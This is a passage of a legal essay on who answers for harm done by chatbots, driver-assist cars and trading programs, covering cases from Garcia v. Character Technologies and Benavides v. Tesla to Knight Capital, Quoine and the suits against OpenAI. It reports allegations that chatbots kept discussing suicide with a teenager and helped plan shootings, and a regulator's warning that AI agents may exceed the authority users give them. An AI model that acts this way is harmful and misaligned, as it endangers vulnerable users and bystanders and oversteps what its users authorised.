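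This division is much easier to make for Lyft's app than for a chatbot. Lyft can change when a notification appears without changing what anybody says. A chatbot's developer shapes its words through training, so an "Uhm" that makes the chatbot seem human is both a design choice and part of what it says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning would let a plaintiff turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design.

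The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants compared their chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has held the First Amendment protects, but did not explain how the words a language model strings together express an idea. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, about whether a person has made an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove.

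Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech affects whether they are a product more than Conway's separate treatment of the two questions suggests. *Winter* excluded ideas from product liability to protect people who share them, and that reason mostly disappears if nobody is expressing anything through the answers. If the answers are protected speech, a developer has both a constitutional defence and a strong argument that they are not a product.

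The defendants argued against the negligence claim that they owed Sewell no duty. Conway accepted that they did not have custody of him in the way a hospital has custody of a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it, and she held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. New York's highest court refused to find a duty on the basis of foreseeability in *Hamilton*, the case about handgun sales. A chatbot company would still be easier to sue in New York than a gun maker was, because it deals directly with its users.

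Google's possible liability matters to any company that supplies a model for someone else's app. Google denied that it had made or run Character.AI's app or supplied any of its parts, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). The supplier of a part can be liable if the part is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Conway held that Google would not be a supplier just because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services.

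Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Internal research at Google had identified the dangers of such models, which could show that Google actually knew the product was defective. Google had also allegedly tailored its services to the company's needs, whereas Twitter in *Taamneh* had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else. A cloud provider that rents out standard computing power would therefore have a much better defence.

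Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal before trial. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all of them, and Duffy reports that other families settled too (*Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* therefore slightly overstates one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations.

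Other plaintiffs are using the same approach. In February 2026 a California court grouped suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield take this as a sign that courts are willing to accept product claims, but the title may reflect only what the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their complaints. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by classing AI systems as products.

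Plaintiffs can also sue without claiming that software is a product. A California judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them continue, and the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube was for negligence. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats ChatGPT as a service, accusing OpenAI of practising law without a licence because ChatGPT helped someone conduct a case without a lawyer.

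### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

A car is clearly a product, so *Benavides v. Tesla* better shows how a jury divides blame between a product's maker and a careless user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

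In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla should have expected inattentive drivers and designed for them. They said the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not built for, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla had not given adequate warnings.

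*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a design defect. A design fails the consumer-expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Both tests depend on what was technically possible when the company made the product, so a 2019 car does not have to match a 2026 one.

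In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The widely quoted figure of $243 million comes from this calculation:

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Naibel Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million (33%) |
| Injuries to Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million (33%) |
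| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla did not owe McGee's $86.4 million share. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The percentages of fault did not reduce the punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct.

If McGee had been the one suing, the same division of fault would have prevented any recovery in most states, because the driver was 67% responsible. Blaming the user is therefore a much stronger defence against the user than against a bystander. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves.

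Tesla argued that no car in the world in 2019 would have prevented the crash. That is relevant, but a plaintiff only has to show that a safer design was feasible, and a feature can be feasible before anyone sells it. Tesla's argument about causation seems stronger, because a man looking at the floor with his foot on the accelerator might well crash in any car, and the jury did give him most of the blame. The plaintiffs could reply that he might not have looked down at all if the car had refused to engage Autopilot on that road. Tesla also said in its motion that there have been reckless drivers for as long as there have been cars, which makes it hard to call this misuse unforeseeable.

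Tesla's publicity also made it harder to blame the driver alone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A company that describes its product as nearly autonomous has trouble persuading a jury that everyone understood it was only an aid.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, was still pending in August. The business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict will discourage safety features. They say a car designed to brake for objects beside the road might also brake for threats that don't exist and cause a crash behind it. That is a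 fair objection to one of the three proposed changes, but a weak one to a camera that watches the driver.

The punitive damages look less secure than the finding of fault. Florida caps them in most cases at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says the cap should be based on its own $42.6 million share, which would make the limit about $128 million. If the cap is based on the plaintiffs' full $129 million, the limit is $387 million, well above the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to calculate the cap as Tesla does, according to Electrek.

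Few similar cases have reached a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California while Autopilot was on, killing the driver. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a directive from 1985 still governs older ones.

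Liability under the new directive is strict. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Under the directive's recitals, this includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

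Under the 1985 rules, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive limits that defence for a company that keeps control after the sale, for instance because it can send updates. The company is liable if the product becomes unsafe because an update was faulty or because the company failed to supply one needed for safety. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers keeps this kind of control for as long as people use the model. The developer may still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict that defence.

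The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complicated program. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in several situations:

- the company does not disclose the evidence that the court ordered it to;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
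- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use;
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation the court can presume the causal link in the same way. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions could greatly help someone injured by an AI system, who might be able to show that it behaved dangerously but not which part of its training was responsible.

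Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's published program into a robot, and a flaw in the program makes the robot defective, the manufacturer is liable but the volunteer is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away an AI model to attract customers to its paid services.

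Under the directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, for example by ignoring an update that would have prevented the injury. A third person's fault, such as a driver's, does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. Under this rule Tesla would have owed the victims all of their compensatory damages, though it could then have tried to recover part of the money from McGee. European courts would almost certainly have awarded much less, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

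A company cannot use its licence terms to avoid these duties. But the directive keeps some of the older limits on product liability. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It also does not treat information as a product, which preserves something like the rule in *Winter*. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether the same advice from a chatbot is merely information or evidence of a defect in the AI system.

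The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive. It dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A business that loses money through a faulty AI system in Europe therefore still depends on its contract and on the law of the country where it sues.

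## Who answers for an automated trading program?

When a trading program goes wrong, the loss is usually purely financial, so product liability law offers little to the people who lose money. Financial regulators have instead placed duties on the firm that connects the program to the market, which it can breach even if nobody intended what the program did. Fraud and market manipulation do require proof of intent, so courts in those cases have had to decide whose intent counts when a program placed the orders.

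### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them up and sent the pieces to the exchanges. That summer Knight rewrote part of SMARS so its customers could use a new service at the New York Stock Exchange.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later traced the failure to 2003. That year, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer so that it would stop once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

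Knight's new code in 2012 reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On the morning of 1 August, orders that used the switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. With nothing counting the shares, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this started Power Peg there too. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million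 and came close to bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

Knight could have said truthfully that a technician had slipped and that the software had then done something nobody at the firm chose. That would not have been a defence under the SEC's market access rule, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls on the risks of that access, and the SEC listed what Knight lacked:

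- SMARS had no check that compared the orders going out with the orders coming in.
- Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning program.
- Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

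The SEC dated the violation from July 2011, when the rule took effect, so Knight had been breaking it for more than a year before the failure on 1 August. Knight would still have been in breach if the technician had copied the code to all eight servers. The SEC also called the violation wilful, which in American securities law means only that a person "knows what he is doing", even if he doesn't know he is breaking a rule.

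The rule still falls short of strict liability. It requires reasonable controls, and a broker that has them does not break it just because an error gets through. It resembles negligence law, except that it does not require proof that anyone was hurt. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Because Knight settled without admitting the SEC's findings, no court tested them. The settlement also left open whether traders who got worse prices that morning could have sued.

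### What regulators require in advance

Under the market access rule, a broker's systems must block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found this inadequate, even though the wording was an honest drafting error.

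The rule also covers customers who trade with their own programs through a broker's connection. A broker therefore can't defend itself by saying the faulty program belonged to someone else.

In the European Union, Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment markets, imposes similar duties on investment firms that trade by algorithm. Their systems must have enough capacity, keep within trading limits and avoid sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. Firms must test and monitor these systems and tell their regulator that they use them. More detailed rules made under Article 17 require a kill switch that can immediately cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders. Under those rules, a firm that buys its trading software from a supplier remains fully responsible to its regulator, though it may be able to recover money from the supplier under their contract.

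Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision, has also required some of the people who write trading programs to register. The rule covers anyone working for a broker who is mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and anyone who supervises this work from day to day. They must pass the same examination as securities traders, so they cannot easily claim that they knew about code but nothing about market rules. The rule does not cover a junior programmer who writes one component to someone else's design, or an engineer at an independent software company.

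The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) tried to go further. It regulates American trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have required limits on orders, testing of algorithms and registration of more trading firms. It would also have let officials inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly, since they regard that code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. It then adopted a short set of principles that leave the exchanges to write rules against disruptive electronic trading.

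Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors. FINRA took the position in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Under this approach, the claim that AI is only a tool becomes a reason to hold the broker that uses it responsible, just as the broker would be responsible for a spreadsheet.

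The FINRA report also warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that their chains of decisions might be hard to audit. It suggested that brokers track what their agents do, restrict what the agents can do, and decide where a person must approve an action. Knight had no such restriction on SMARS at the point where orders left for the market, though SMARS was a far simpler program.

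### Finding intent in a program's design

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it, usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Congress made it a crime in 2010. Cancelling an order isn't enough to prove spoofing, because fast traders cancel nearly all their orders for ordinary reasons; lawyers in the leading case put the figure at 98%. A prosecutor has to show what the trader intended when the order was placed, even though a program placed it and the trader may not have been watching.

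That case is *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The opinion explains the method with an example. Suppose corn futures trade at $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. He places a small order to buy at $3.00 and then several very large orders to sell, at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders think sellers are flooding the market, and the price drops. He buys at $3.00 and cancels the large orders. He can then reverse the scheme to sell at a higher price.

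Michael Coscia had two programs that did this automatically for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, which took about two-thirds of a second, he sold five contracts, used orders for 184 contracts to push the price down, and bought five back at the lower price. He made $1.4 million by repeating this tens of thousands of times.

The best evidence of Coscia's intent came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and be used to "pump" the market. The design matched that request, as the programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as part of it was filled, or once the small order on the other side had gone through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones.

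When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia why only the large orders had these safeguards, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a version of the tool defence, and a weak one because he had commissioned the programming himself. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

Coscia had a better argument, which was that many lawful orders also cancel themselves in certain circumstances. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, disappears unless someone accepts all of it at once. His large orders were also real while they lasted, and other traders accepted some of them. The court replied that a lawful trader wants the order to go through if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to go through. That seems correct on these figures. The distinction would be much harder to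 apply to a program that had arrived at the same pattern by trial and error, because nobody would have asked for a decoy, so there would be no request for a programmer like Park to describe.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Intent and knowledge can matter in contract disputes too. A court may refuse to enforce a bargain if one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake, but when two programs trade, the parties may learn of the bargain only after it is made. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with such a case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

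Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, meaning it kept offers open so that customers could always find someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made these offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and over the next six days the old ones ran out. On 19 April, because the market was nearly empty, the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

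That price came from the trading firm B2C2. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written its trading program almost alone. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the exchange had too few orders for the program to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

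Quoine argued that its two customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew this or should have known. Four of the five judges rejected the argument. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the court had to look at what Boonen knew. The court asked whether, when he wrote the fallback price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake.

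The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. Menon extended the inquiry to cover the period up to the moment of the trade. Otherwise someone could notice that another firm's system had failed, leave a program running to exploit the failure, and still plead ignorance because the code was a year old.

The evidence favoured Boonen on both points. He had included the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a strange market. He had lowered the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. Nothing suggested he had heard about Quoine's problem before the trades. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about any term of the contracts. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract.

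Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, objecting that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Quoine would have had to prove either that Boonen foresaw this particular breakdown or that he believed every possible trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. That was easy to answer, because Boonen emailed Quoine the morning after the trades under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades as long as no innocent third party lost out as a result.

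The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a human check and could have bargained for a right to review unusual trades. That is a fair point about professional traders, but it is less persuasive about the two customers, because Quoine's software bought the ether in their names.

None of the judges treated the programs as having made the contracts on their own account. They disagreed only about when a firm can get out of a contract its program made. But the majority's method depends on the program being deterministic, and the trial judge had warned that the law might have to develop for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own". If an AI agent negotiates a price that its programmers never considered, a court will learn very little from what they knew. Mance's test would still work, because it does not depend on what any programmer was thinking.

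### The outside toolmaker

Park faced no charges for writing Coscia's programs. Prosecutors later said he had not known Coscia meant to do anything wrong, according to *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. That view is generous, since Park had heard the words "decoy" and "pump", but the ban on spoofing was very new in 2011 and he may not have realised the plan was illegal.

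Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, built a customised trading program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and testified at Thakkar's trial. Thakkar placed no orders himself. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one charge of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Before the trial, Law360's *USA v. Thakkar* suggested that this could be the first spoofing prosecution of a software engineer for what other people did with his program. The conspiracy described in the indictment began in October 2011, though press reports often connected the program with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed.

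At the 2019 trial, Thakkar's lawyer compared him to someone who sells a mobile phone that the buyer later uses in a drug deal. The defence also pointed out that the program had lawful uses, such as placing fill-and-kill orders on exchanges that did not offer them. Thakkar earned $24,000 for the work, while Sarao made more than $13 million from illegal trades, according to *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, a Bloomberg Law article by two practising lawyers.

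Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because prosecutors had produced no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. He also refused to instruct the jury on wilful blindness, the rule that treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. The jury split ten to two for acquittal on the remaining claim, that Thakkar had aided and abetted Sarao. Prosecutors decided not to retry him, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports, and the judge ended the case.

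A hung jury sets no precedent, so *Thakkar* shows little beyond how hard these cases are to prove. The comparison with a phone salesman is weak because a shop sells the same phone to everyone, whereas Thakkar's company wrote this program for one trader. That is closer to the tailoring that can still make a supplier liable under *Cox v. Sony*. The prosecution struggled because it lacked evidence about what Thakkar knew. A civil case requires less proof, and his company later settled one that the CFTC had brought over the same software.

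An older case concerned AVCO Financial, which in the 1990s sold a program named Recurrence that tracked the market in Swiss franc futures and signalled when to buy and sell. AVCO told customers to follow the signals without thinking for themselves. One advertisement claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. AVCO's advertised figures came from simulated trades, and customers who followed the real signals lost substantial amounts.

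The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli, for fraud and for acting as a commodity trading advisor without registering. Vartuli replied that AVCO only published software, and that the First Amendment does not let the government require a licence to publish. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit held that AVCO was an advisor because telling people when to trade was its whole business, not a sideline to a newspaper or magazine.

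The free speech argument failed because of how AVCO marketed its program. Its advertisements told users to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and warned that they would need a "lack of ego". The judges concluded that AVCO expected the customer to be "an automaton". A signal that works "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient" is more like a command to a machine than a statement of opinion, so the First Amendment did not protect the program as AVCO sold it.

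This reasoning weakens the tool defence, which relies on a user who makes a choice. A seller that has told its customers to make no choices cannot easily blame them afterwards. The reasoning applies even more directly to an AI agent that places the trades itself, because nobody reads its signals. A chatbot that discusses whether the franc is overvalued is much closer to a newsletter.

*Vartuli* has limits as a precedent. The defendants lost because of false advertising and a missing registration, and the court did not hold that a seller must pay for losses caused by bad signals. They had to give up $701,534, their net income from the sales. The court also reversed part of the order against them because it restricted the program even where the program was speech. The Southern District of New York's *Commodity Futures Trading v. AVCO Financial Corp* (1998) identifies Michael Gent as the program's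 developer. He was cleared of all the charges because he was not responsible for the false claims.

### Which duties depend on a licence

The duties that Knight broke apply only in an industry where firms need official permission to operate. The market access rule binds brokers and dealers, Article 17 binds investment firms, and FINRA can register only people who work for its members. A furniture retailer whose AI purchasing agent buys a thousand unwanted chairs breaks none of these rules, even if it made all of Knight's mistakes, whereas a broker that uses the same AI model to trade shares must follow all the rules that cover its business.

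Someone suing the retailer for negligence could still cite the financial rules, which show that order limits, a second check on new code and an off switch are practical precautions for a firm that lets software act quickly with real money. A judge could treat the rules as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but would not have to. Unlike the SEC in Knight's case, the plaintiff would also need to prove a duty and an injury, and to get past the usual limits on suing for purely financial loss.

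The rest of this law applies whether or not someone holds a licence. The American ban on spoofing covers "any person", and the rules in *Quoine* come from ordinary contract law. Some advisors must register with the CFTC, but the fraud rules for advisors apply even to those who are exempt. AVCO had never registered, but it became an advisor because of what its program did. A developer that sells an AI agent for choosing futures trades could come under the same rules even if it never thought of itself as a financial firm.

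## Does a chatbot maker answer for what users do with its answers?

AVCO told its customers to follow its trading signals without thinking. OpenAI's terms of use instead warn people not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. If someone is hurt, the company can say that the user knew this and made the final choice. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits linking its chatbot to psychological harm, injury or death.

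In some of these suits the user was the victim, and in others the user attacked other people. Blaming the user is usually a weaker defence against a bystander's claim, as in *Benavides*. But most of the bystanders in the chatbot cases were victims of deliberate crimes, and courts are more willing to let a supplier blame a criminal than a distracted driver.

### Misuse by the person who died

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court that August. They say the chatbot became his "confidant and therapist" and went on discussing suicide with him for months, even though OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims strict product liability and negligence,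 both for defective design and for failure to warn. It also accuses OpenAI of relaxing ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, because it already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If that is right, the family has good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

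OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

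This is the tool defence in contractual form, and its weak point is the word "unforeseeable". A company that writes a rule against using its product for self-harm has foreseen that use. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have expected it. Less extreme misuse does not bar a claim in California, but it can reduce the damages by the injured person's share of the blame.

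The argument about causation is stronger. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with exceptions, and a jury might decide that Adam would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. But his history also helps his parents if he told ChatGPT about it, because OpenAI's system then had information showing that he needed more care. No court appears to have ruled on the misuse plea yet.

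### "Factual responses" at Florida State

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student who was then 20. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Others have also sued. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a suit by Reese Gourley. Elizabeth Mall's and Madison Askins's complaints, both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, name Altman as a defendant as well as OpenAI.

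An OpenAI spokesman said that ChatGPT had provided "factual responses to questions", with information available from public sources across the internet, and had not encouraged anything illegal (The Indiana Lawyer, *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds. It objects to a journalist's statement that ChatGPT "advised" the gunman about what would attract media attention, because the program seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal a murderous purpose.

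If a search engine would have produced the same facts in a minute, the attack would probably have happened without ChatGPT, and Joshi would struggle to prove causation. That objection is weaker if the chatbot combined scattered facts to suit one person's plan, or kept answering after the purpose had become clear. Determining which of these happened requires reading the whole conversation rather than a few quoted lines.

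OpenAI has argued in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has also had to answer a free speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She can cite *Garcia*, in which another Florida federal judge refused to throw out claims against a chatbot maker on First Amendment grounds (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025), although the ruling does not bind the judge in her case.

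An older decision, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), is probably closer. It concerned a manual for contract killers that a man had followed when he murdered three people. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect such deliberate help, even in the form of printed instructions. *Rice* therefore rules out any claim that factual information is always protected. It helps Joshi much less on intent, because OpenAI forbids violent uses and nobody suggests that the company wanted the attack.

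### Tumbler Ridge and the banned account

OpenAI says it could not have known about the gunman in Florida, but in June 2025 its automated systems flagged the account of another shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for "gun violence activity and planning", as one lawsuit puts it. Staff reviewed the conversations, debated whether to tell the police, decided against it and banned her. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

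On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account it had banned.

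In April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. On 2 September, 30 more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia sued in the autumn, saying that OpenAI's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

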